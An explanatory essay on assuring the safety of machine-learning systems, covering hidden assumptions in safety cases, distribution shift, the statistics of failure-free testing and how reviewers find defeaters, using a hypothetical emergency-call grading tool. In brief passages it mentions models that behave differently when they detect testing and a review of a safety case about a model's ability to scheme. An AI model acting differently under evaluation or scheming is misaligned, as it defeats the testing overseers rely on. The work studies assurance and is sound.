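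*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes unknown combinations of known factors from unknown factors. Computers can search for the combinations. Ten factors with five values each produce 9,765,625 combinations, and a computer that simulated one per second would finish in about 113 days. But the search would not include an eleventh factor that nobody had listed. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that became stranded because a concert that was not on their street had overloaded the mobile phone network. A simulator that modelled rain and traffic perfectly would not have revealed this problem unless somebody had thought to include phone reception.

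Even when developers know the relevant factors, they can misjudge how often those factors coincide by treating them as independent. Suppose low sun affects 5% of driving time and children are crossing the road during 2% of it. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.1% of the time. But if half of the crossings happen on the way to school, when the sun is low, they coincide 1% of the time, ten times as often. ISO 21448 requires developers to account for such dependence if their argument relies on a scenario being rare. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to measure these patterns using data from customers' cars, but they have not yet settled how to represent the distributions and correlations.

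As with the emergency calls, all of this depends on a representative sample. Ten million kilometres of driving in dry cities provide little evidence about driving on mountain roads in winter.

### The data cover those conditions

If a steel beam holds three tonnes, engineers can be confident that it will hold two, because physics connects the load they tested to lighter ones. No comparable law connects a trained model's test examples to new cases, so the model can do well on average and still fail on a kind of case that its developers never separated from the rest.

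A *hidden subgroup* is a set of cases within a labelled category that the labels don't distinguish and on which the model performs differently. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues studied the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). One of their examples was a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 1 means it always ranks an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without, and 0.5 means it is guessing.

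Many of the patients with collapsed lungs had already received treatment, so a chest drain was visible on their X-rays. A drain is a good clue that someone has had a collapsed lung, and the model scored 0.94 on patients with one but only 0.77 on those without. The overall score was therefore most misleading for patients without a drain, who had the greatest need for the model because a doctor may not yet have diagnosed them.

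The researchers considered three ways to find such groups. Experts can list important subgroups in advance, reviewers can look for patterns in the model's errors, or an algorithm can search for clusters of similar cases. But experts may not think of chest drains, reviewers see only errors on cases in the test set, and an algorithm may group images by features that have no medical meaning. None of these methods would have found the interpreted emergency calls from the test data alone, because the centre kept those calls in a separate archive.

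In Burton's causal model, a gap in the training data leaves the trained model with a weakness that has no effect until a particular kind of input triggers it and the model gives a wrong output. That output then causes a dangerous failure unless another part of the system catches it. A developer might therefore prevent the failure by improving the data, testing directly for the weakness, or adding a check that operates during use.

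These measures are most persuasive in combination, but the evidence for them may rest on the same assumption. In Burton's example of a pedestrian detector, one remedy for poor generalisation is a balanced training set, judged by how well it covers a model of the operating conditions. If that model omits people using wheelchairs, a data set without any wheelchairs can appear complete. Comparison with other sensors could still catch some of the pedestrians the detector misses, and this check doesn't depend entirely on the model of the operating conditions.

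### Showing each part safe shows the whole safe

Engineers of conventional systems can often test parts separately. A valve supplier states how its valve can fail and how often, and the engineers combine this with what they know about the other parts. The combined analysis is trustworthy if the parts fail for unrelated reasons, or if the engineers know the reasons they share.

Such reasons are harder to find in learned parts. Suppose a camera model and a radar model each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if the radar model misses a tenth of the people the camera model misses, perhaps because both had too few wheelchair users in their training data, both will miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. That is a hundred times as many, yet each model's test report would be the same in both cases.

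Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus it was following. The car detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking system ignored that half in favour of the front. The detector would have passed this case if tested alone.

The boundary of the "whole" may also be too narrow. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) links AI and greater automation in open surroundings to emergent complexity, meaning behaviour that engineers can't readily predict from the parts. One robotaxi that stops when it loses its connection may be a nuisance, but if a hundred stop at once after an earthquake, they could block the roads that ambulances need, even though each car is following its own safety rule.

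One repair is to give every component its own assurance case, which lists what the component guarantees and what it needs from other components. Adler and Klaes suggest that manufacturers build their cases from their suppliers' cases in this way. A camera supplier might guarantee a detection rate only if the lens is clean, and the manufacturer would then have to show that something keeps it clean. This exposes mismatches between parts before anyone assembles them.

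However, suppliers can promise only what they understand about their own components, and may want to hide the details from competitors. A guarantee about a learned component is also usually an average over some set of inputs, so a tracker might perform well on typical detections but badly on the odd ones that this system's detector produces. Tests of the complete system can find many such interactions if they include the situations in which the interactions occur.

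### What was shown at release stays true

A model with fixed parameters doesn't wear out, but a true claim about its safety can still become false, because the claim also depends on the world in which people use the model. A bridge's conditions change too, as traffic gets heavier over the years, but steel usually cracks in ways that inspectors understand, and the bridge's designers leave a margin for wear.

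*Distribution shift* means that the cases a model meets in use differ statistically from those in its training or test data. Let *x* be an input, such as the transcript of an emergency call, and *y* the correct answer, such as "urgent". The probability of seeing the pair is

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

Either factor can change. A new phone network that distorts voices changes P(*x*), the mix of transcripts that reach the model. If a dangerous new drug arrives in the city, "he's just very sleepy" may become much more likely to describe an overdose. That would change P(*y* | *x*), the probability that a call with those words is urgent.

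Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that a model can remain useful beyond its original data if the relationship between inputs and answers is stable, as it may be when a physical mechanism produces it. If the relationship changes, the model is reliable only while its training conditions persist. They warn that even minor changes can have large effects, and that small differences between training and use are normal because of sensor noise, manufacturing tolerances and recalibration.

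A model's performance can drop when it is used at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a pneumonia-detection model on X-rays from two American hospital systems. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* reports a score of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, using the same scale as the collapsed-lung study. The researchers also found that a model could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common in one system's images than in the other's, so an image's origin helped predict pneumonia during training but was no help at a new hospital.

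Time can have a similar effect. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were probably sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even so, a safety argument that relied on nurses having time to respond to alerts for 9% of patients would have needed reassessment.

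Providers can monitor a system after release, retest it, or have it pass unfamiliar inputs to a person. Passing inputs to a person can help with the distorted phone calls, because the transcripts look unusual, but not with the new drug, because the words "he's just very sleepy" look the same as before. That change would show only in the patients' outcomes, and by then someone may have died. Some general-purpose models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the original result might not have reflected normal use even on the day of release.

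### Which doubts can more work remove?

More work can reduce doubts about the data and about how the parts interact, as long as the system and its conditions stay fixed. A provider can collect more interpreted calls, test the camera and radar together, and search millions of combinations of known factors. These tasks may be expensive, but each has a target, and the provider can measure progress toward it.

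Engineers can fix some problems with requirements by clarifying vague wording and adding limits after watching the system in use. But they can't resolve a disagreement about what the system ought to do, such as when a car may break traffic law. Someone has to decide that before the engineers can continue.

The remaining three assumptions can't be proved in an open environment. A search for hazards can't show that none were missed, a description of a city can't cover everything that might happen there, and evidence gathered before release can't guarantee that the world won't change. A provider can make the possible errors rarer or less harmful, but can't rule them out.

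One way round this is to restrict the system until its surroundings are nearly closed. Burton and colleagues mention motorway systems that operate only on certain stretches, in limited weather and without overtaking. Such restrictions make the description more credible, but they also remove some of the reasons for having the system.

The other is to replace the claim of completeness with a claim about a rate, as ISO 21448 does for unknown scenarios. A provider can't prove that it has listed every dangerous scenario, but it can test by driving whether unlisted scenarios cause fewer than 3 dangerous moments per million kilometres. This test still assumes that the test driving resembles future driving. Relying on one doubtful sample is better than relying on several doubtful lists, because a regulator can ask how the provider chose the sample and compare it with what happens later.

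Outsiders can easily find some omissions in a safety case, and a provider shouldn't blame those on an open world. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. The reviewers saw on first reading that the safety case was incomplete. One problem was that it treated the ability as something a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part.

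### Do lists of controls avoid these assumptions?

All six assumptions can also fail when a provider uses a list of controls as proof of acceptable risk. The people who wrote the list had to imagine the hazards, the conditions and the kind of system. An assessor who checks items one at a time may not notice that two of them fail together, and a pass applies only to the day of the inspection.

The strictest safety integrity level in older standards, SIL 4, has a target failure probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 each time someone needs the safety function. Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that models for common classification tasks generally make between 1 error in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. A committee could label a table of AI measures "SIL 4", but a model that passed every item might still fail at least ten times as often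 as that level allows.

Lists can still fill gaps that others in the industry already know about. A hospital that had never thought about chest drains would benefit from a list that included testing on patients without them. But a hazard new to everyone would be missing from both the list and the safety case.

### Is any engineered system complete?

An engineer might reply that no bridge or aircraft has ever fully met these assumptions. Designers have always missed some hazards, yet people still accept that bridges can be safe. On this view, some doubt is unavoidable, and the useful question is how much remains.

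The reply is correct, and researchers on autonomous systems largely accept it. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) notes that other safety-critical systems have many of the same specification problems, but argues that autonomy makes them worse because autonomous systems run for a long time in surroundings that designers can't fully anticipate. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues likewise think existing safety processes remain valid but need additional methods, especially when machine learning handles perception and decisions.

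Conventional engineering usually keeps the remaining doubt small through long experience with similar products, a mechanism that engineers understand, and a person who can step in when something unexpected happens. A new learning system may lack all three, which would make the doubt larger and harder to estimate.

A stricter acceptance criterion leaves less room for doubt. Suppose 1% of life-threatening calls involve conditions that the call-grading tool's provider never considered, and the tool misses a tenth of them. These calls alone add 1 miss per 1,000 life-threatening calls, which is all the provider's criterion allows. If the criterion were 1 miss in 20, the same omission would barely matter. A rough list of conditions may therefore be enough to support a modest safety claim but not a demanding one, even with the same system and evidence.

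The provider can then estimate how common the unlisted cases are, how badly the system might handle them, and how much of the permitted risk they would use up. These estimates will be uncertain, but they give a regulator more to challenge than a bare assumption that the list is complete.

### The six assumptions compared

| Assumption | Main repair | Doubt that remains | Can more work settle it? | Effect on a list of controls |
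|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards have been identified | Systematic hazard analysis; adding hazards found in use | Analysts may share a blind spot | No, but it can reduce the likely harm from missed hazards | A list adds the industry's experience but not hazards new to everyone |
| The requirements capture safe behaviour | Limits on behaviour; a narrower function | A missing limit, or disagreement about what the system should do | Partly; some questions need a public decision | The list's own requirements may have the same gap |
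| The operating conditions have been fully described | Explicit assumptions; statistical testing for unknown scenarios; restricted use | Unknown factors; unrepresentative testing | Only if the provider can close off the surroundings | Controls fit the conditions their authors imagined |
| The data cover those conditions | More varied data; searches for hidden subgroups; checks during use | Groups missing from both the data and the description | Largely, for conditions the provider has described | "Data quality" can pass while a group is missing |
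| Showing each part safe shows the whole safe | Guarantees between components; tests of the complete system | Shared causes of failure; untested interactions | Largely, for a fixed system in known conditions | Checking items separately can hide the problem |
| What was shown at release stays true | Monitoring; retesting; passing unfamiliar inputs to people | Changes in what a familiar input means | No, because the claim is about the future | A pass describes only the day of the check |

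## How low a failure rate can testing support?

A provider that can't show that its list of conditions is complete can instead claim a failure rate and test whether the system meets it. The number of tests it runs limits how low a rate it can claim. The emergency-call tool missed none of the 3,000 life-threatening calls in its test set, which is just enough to support the provider's criterion of at most 1 miss in 1,000.

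### A test without a miss

Let *p* be the tool's true miss rate and *n* the number of life-threatening calls in the test. If the calls are independent and the tool has the same chance of missing each one, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high miss rate makes a clean result unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of

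(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this approximation gives 3,000 calls, five more than the exact answer of 2,995.

The 95% confidence in this result means that a tool that misses at least 1 call in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean this tool has a 95% chance of missing fewer than that, because that chance also depends on how likely the tool was to be that reliable before anyone tested it.

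| Highest miss rate claimed | Calls without a miss (95% confidence) | Time to collect them at 2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 15 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 150 years |

All these figures depend on the calls being independent, and in a call centre they may not be. If the 3,000 calls came from 1,000 incidents with three callers each, and the tool always graded the three alike, the provider would have only 1,000 independent tests, which would support a claim of 3 misses in 1,000.

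### The cost of a single miss

A good tool can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses only 1 call in 10,000, ten times better than the criterion, still has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 2,995 calls. The provider can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one miss. The chance of seeing no misses or one is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹,

where the second term counts the *n* places where the single miss could occur. Setting this equal to 0.05 with *p* = 0.001 gives about 4,740 calls, or more than two years' worth at this centre.

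The provider has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it runs 2,995 calls and extends the test only after seeing a miss, a tool exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Developers will usually want to fix the cause of the miss, but the fixed tool is a new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix could do. They also show that repeated fixing improves a program slowly once the common faults have been found and only rare ones remain. In their data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

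### Calls unlike the test calls

These results also assume that the test calls are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose instead that a share *e* of real life-threatening calls are of kinds missing from the tests. The tests include the other kinds, but perhaps in the wrong proportions. Let *w* be the largest factor by which any included kind is more common in reality than in the tests. If callers with strong accents make up 5% of the test calls and 10% of the real ones, *w* is at least 2.

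For the kinds in the tests, the worst case is that all the misses occur in whichever kind the testers under-represented most, which raises the miss rate from *p* to *wp*. The tests provide no evidence about the absent kinds, so a cautious reviewer assumes that the tool misses all of those calls. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives

real miss rate ≤ (1 − *e*)*wp* + *e*.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend the same kind of caution for any doubtful assumption. They suggest getting a conservative estimate by assuming that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

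With *p* = 0.001, *w* = 1 and *e* = 0.002 (four emergencies a year of an untested kind), the bound is 0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002, or about 3 misses in 1,000, three times what the criterion allows. More tests of the same kind can reduce *p*, but even if *p* were zero, the bound would still be 2 in 1,000. Wrong proportions are easier to deal with. If *e* were zero and *w* were 2, the provider could make up for the imbalance with 5,990 clean calls instead of 2,995.

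The bound can be very pessimistic. Interpreted calls made up 3% of the centre's emergencies, so with *e* = 0.03 the formula gives about 31 misses in 1,000, but the tool actually missed about 5 in 1,000. The provider can test the tool on interpreted calls and measure its failure rate, instead of assuming it misses them all. The original test was large enough, but its archive left out interpreted calls. A fair sample of 2,995 calls would have included about 90 of them, and the tool would have missed about 15.

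Estimating *e* is harder for kinds of call that nobody has noticed. Staff could take a random sample of live calls and count those unlike anything in the tests, without having to find out what happened to the patients. If they found none in 1,500 calls, they could be 95% confident that *e* was below about 0.002. But the bound would still be 3 in 1,000, and staff might not recognise an unfamiliar call.

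### Doubt about the argument itself

A reviewer may doubt the whole argument, not just the sample. For example, the developers may have seen the test calls, or somebody may have copied the labels from the tool's own output. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how much such doubt can matter.

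Suppose the reviewer is confident to degree 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *y* if she is right and the system always fails if she is wrong. Her probability that the system fails on the next use is then

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If she is 99% confident that the tool misses at most 1 emergency in 1,000, the worst-case chance of a miss is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 11 in 1,000. The tool probably misses 1 or fewer in 1,000, but most of the total comes from the possibility, which she can't exclude, that it is useless. To bring the worst case down to 1 in 1,000, she would have to be 99.91% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 10,000.

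If a reviewer doubts only the tool, 3,000 correct answers do reduce her worry that it always fails. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who starts out 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. The worst-case failure rate is about 1 in 95 before any tests, and about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 successful ones. But this calculation assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. If the reviewer doubts those assumptions, more successes from the same test don't remove her doubt.

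Small doubts also add up. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it. The call-grading argument has ten numbered assumptions, so a 1% doubt about each could leave up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this method to part of a safety case and finds that 95% confidence in the top claim requires much higher confidence in every claim below it. The sum often overstates the total doubt, because one mistake may lie behind several of the individual doubts. The percentages are also judgements, and a reviewer may have little basis for choosing 1% over 3%.

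### Cars and aircraft

The formula for clean tests requires many more tests when failures have to be very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

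That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. More frequent harms can be tested for in fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate. A developer could then argue that fewer injuries imply fewer deaths, but this assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers.

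A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But the company would probably have released the car to the public by then, so the miles would be evidence about a risk people were already taking.

Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft systems that must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They calculated that if a system runs for some period without failure, an observer with no earlier evidence should give it only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. Even that much confidence in a billion hours of failure-free operation would take a billion hours of observation, or about 114,000 years. Earlier knowledge of the system helps only if it is already very strong. In another example, a system had run for a thousand hours without failure, and the target was a 50:50 chance of lasting a million. To conclude that the system met the target,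 an observer would have had to believe before the test that it almost did, so the test would have added very little.

### Using evidence from before the tests

A provider usually knows something before the test, such as how similar tools have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, which states how likely the assessor considered every possible failure rate before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

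*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor only for the few beliefs that she can defend. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. Suppose she is 90% confident, before the test, that the call-grading tool misses at most 1 emergency in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad tool is most likely to produce a clean result. After *n* calls without a miss, the odds that the tool meets its criterion are

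(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ.

The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 830 calls, compared with 2,995 when the assessor uses no prior evidence. But if she had started only 50% confident, she would have needed 3,270. The method can therefore require more testing than the standard calculation when the earlier evidence is weak.

The 90% also needs support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's simple model of a development method's track record, an observer who has seen the method succeed in all *n* attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the provider would need eight earlier tools, built the same way for similar work, that had all met the target of 1 in 10,000. Showing through tests alone that one of those tools met the target would take almost 30,000 calls without a failure.

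Engineers first used the method for systems such as nuclear shutdown software, where they expected no failures in testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to road tests in which some failures occur. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, then showed that the kind of failure matters. They modelled a driverless car's safety monitor, which can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it does not matter whether the records distinguish the two kinds of error.

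After a single error, an analysis that distinguishes kinds of error can give a very different result from one that ignores them. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each kind. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor may then be incapable of the kind of error that occurred, so that one error reduces her confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If she can justify a minimum for each kind, she can recover her confidence, but in one example this takes about a thousand times as many successes as she would expect from an analysis that ignores the kinds. An assessor with vague failure records may therefore be far too optimistic even when she thinks she is being cautious.

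Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that results are independent. When they allowed for some doubt about it, the assessor's confidence rose at first as successes accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean the car has been driving in easy conditions, where even a poor monitor would do well. Their results apply only until the surroundings change or the software changes significantly.

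### Reliability models for learned classifiers

The calculations so far treat the tool as a sealed box that is either right or wrong. Dong and colleagues' model for learned classifiers also uses evidence about how the model responds to small changes in its inputs. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small regions, estimate how often real use falls into each region, and estimate how often the model errs there by varying known examples. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all regions, of

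(share of real inputs in the region) × (failure rate in the region).

Suppose the call-grading tool misses 0.5 in 1,000 clear emergency calls and 4 in 1,000 noisy ones. At a centre where 10% of emergency calls are noisy, the overall rate is 0.85 in 1,000, which meets the criterion. At a centre where 20% are noisy, it is 1.2 in 1,000, which does not. The provider can calculate this from the two separate rates without running new tests, but could not do so from a single overall rate. Dong and colleagues also suggest that estimates of this kind could supply the prior knowledge for conservative Bayesian inference.

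However, the model assumes that inputs close to each other have the same correct answer. This assumption is reasonable for two photographs that differ slightly in brightness, but not for "he's breathing" and "he's not breathing", which differ by one word. The sum also gives no weight to regions that nobody has identified, so the model doesn't remove the term *e* for untested kinds of call. For similar reasons, Burton expects that direct testing will usually need support from other evidence, such as an analysis of the model's weaknesses.

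Bishop and colleagues show that an expert can justify lower failure rates if she believes that a program may have no faults at all, perhaps because it is very simple and engineers have formally verified it. This argument works poorly for learned classifiers. Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier will always make some errors, and point out that even the best pedestrian detectors have continued to make mistakes in large evaluations.

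### Why testing alone can't rule out rare catastrophes

Suppose the public would accept a particular catastrophe at most once in 100 million uses of a system. To show through testing that the system meets this limit, the provider would need about 300 million uses without the catastrophe. Even if the provider could simulate that many, untested situations would have to make up less than 1 in 100 million real uses, and the reviewer's doubt about the argument would have to be just as small. A reviewer who was 99.9% sure of the argument would still have to allow for a worst-case failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the limit.

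Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one in a million random requests defeats a safeguard, an attacker who finds such a request may then send only that one. In the formula for unrepresentative tests, *w* could then be as high as a million, and the bound would not exclude any failure rate.

A provider might try to split the problem in two. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that its safeguards then let the failure cause harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of harm, even if the two are related, as long as the provider measures the second in cases where the system has failed. For example, the centre could meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 if the tool missed at most 1 emergency in 100 and the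 handlers overlooked at most 1 in 10 of those misses. The provider could support the first figure with 299 emergency calls that the tool handled without a miss, and the second with 29 misses that the handlers all caught, though its confidence that both figures hold might be only 90%.

But at a rate of 1 in 100, it would take about 2,900 emergency calls to produce 29 real misses, so the provider would save almost nothing. It could hire actors to stage the misses, but would then have to show that handlers respond to real callers in the same way. For a catastrophe, staged failures may be the only ones available.

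Engineers at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant instead lowered the reliability they required of the software that shuts down the reactor. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant also had a simpler shutdown system that used no software. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, assessors should never assume that safety-critical software will fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

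## How can a reviewer judge whether the argument is sound?

Even the best test results need an argument that the tests resemble real use and leave out nothing important. The person who writes that argument usually works for the company that wants approval. Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, thinks this arrangement leads to false conclusions. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, she gave confirmation bias as her first reason for opposing a safety case regime in the United States.

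Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. An engineer whose job is to show that the call-grading tool is safe will collect calls it graded correctly, and has little reason to look for a separate archive of interpreted calls. According to another message in the discussion, Leveson also worries that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging them.

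### How practitioners replied

Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that confirmation bias is a problem. But Wilkinson replies that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and that Leveson gives the regulator too little attention. Prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. Chambers (2014), in *NYTimes*, adds that developers answer prescribed questions in whatever way makes them look best, and don't answer questions that nobody asks.

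Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, objects to the term more than to the worry. A reader faced with hundreds of pages, half of them too mathematical to follow, may well accept the conclusion on faith. But Ladkin also notes that critics can nearly always find flaws in a safety argument, and that some systems with flawed arguments turn out to be safe. If a reviewer finds the argument for the call-grading tool unsound, the tool may still be safe, but the provider hasn't shown that it is. Under a rule that requires evidence before release, that is enough reason to withhold approval.

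Nobody in this exchange showed that safety cases can do without a determined critic. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count confirmation bias among the credible objections to safety cases, though they dismiss some others as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. The practical question is therefore how to organise the criticism.

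### Listing and answering defeaters

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has the developer look for challenges to each layer of the argument before starting on the next. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as hospital records of ten emergencies that the tool graded non-urgent. An *undercutting* challenge shows that the evidence does not support the claim. If the developers had already seen the test calls, for example, the tool might still be accurate, but the test result would no longer be a reason to think so.

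In *Eliminative argumentation*, confidence in a claim comes mainly from listing the reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether removing a doubt should raise a reader's confidence or only restore it to where it was before the doubt came up. Arguably it should only restore it, because a reader who hadn't thought of the problem was too confident to begin with.

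Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend addressing doubts about the evidence, rather than the system, in a separate *confidence argument*. For the call-grading tool, the safety argument would deal with missed emergencies, while the confidence argument would give reasons to trust the labels, such as two doctors having graded every test call independently. If nobody knows what happened to patients who recovered at home, that gap is an *assurance deficit*, and the confidence argument has to justify tolerating it. Hawkins reports that most safety cases mix the two kinds of argument, which makes them long and rambling and hides the reasoning about risk.

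Assurance 2.0, the method for rigorous assurance cases, sets the strictest standard. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible confidence", meaning the search for objections has been so thorough that no new information would change the decision. They assess a case's logic, the probability of its claims, how it stands up to challenge, and the risks that remain.

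Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top one. The provider may be able to refute the defeater with evidence, but if the defeater is right, the provider has to change the system or the argument. A minor doubt may remain only if somebody assesses and explicitly accepts its risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's method also allows for a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, wanted something similar, along with "pitiless non-advocate reviews".

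### One defeater from objection to concession

A reviewer of the call-grading tool objects that the test set contains no calls made through an interpreter. This undercuts the inference from 3,000 correct grades to performance in real use. The safety case therefore does not yet support the claim that the installed tool misses at most 1 emergency in 1,000, or the claim that the risk is acceptable.

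The provider finds the missing archive and tests the tool on it. The tool misses about 1 interpreted emergency in 6, which confirms the reviewer's concern. The provider adds a rule that sends a call straight to a handler if anyone asks for an interpreter. In a test on 300 archived emergencies, the rule catches 285. In the other 15, nobody says "interpreter" during the first minute.

The centre gets about 60 interpreted emergencies a year. The rule will fail to catch roughly 3 of them, and the tool will miss about one every two years. The provider can't eliminate the tool's misses, so it records about one every two years as a residual doubt.

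That concession uses up a quarter of the 2 misses a year that the criterion allows. The tool can now miss only 1.5 of the other 1,940 emergencies, or about 0.77 per 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the provider needs about 3,870 test calls without a miss. It has 3,000, so it needs about 870 more before it can make its original claim again. A reviewer who marked the objection as "answered" when the new rule went in would not have noticed this shortfall.

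The repair also depends on the handlers recognising the emergencies that the rule sends them, so somebody has to raise this new doubt as the next defeater.

### How does anyone know the list of defeaters is complete?

A list of defeaters, like a list of hazards, can be incomplete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* offers a checklist to remind the author of possible defeaters, covering faulty logic, uncertainty about the future, gaps in coverage and psychological bias. One entry concerns words that change meaning partway through an argument. For example, "uplift", the help that an AI model gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the claims supporting it. The team can also hold a pre-mortem, in which its members imagine that the safety case has failed and work out the most likely reason.

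The search then moves outwards, first to colleagues who had no part in writing the case and then to third parties. The paper compares this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution have opposing biases. The comparison is a little generous, because a prosecutor can compel witnesses and a judge decides the outcome, whereas an AI developer usually has more staff than its critics and controls what they see. Outsiders can still make a large difference. In one example the paper cites, external reviewers discovered that a missile defence system was at risk of launching by accident. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

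If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many defeaters they both missed. Say one finds 12 defeaters in the call-grading case, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters. If she found half of all the defeaters, her 10 are half of a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. This assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find and that the reviewers don't share blind spots. Two reviewers with the same training will tend to find the same defeaters, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

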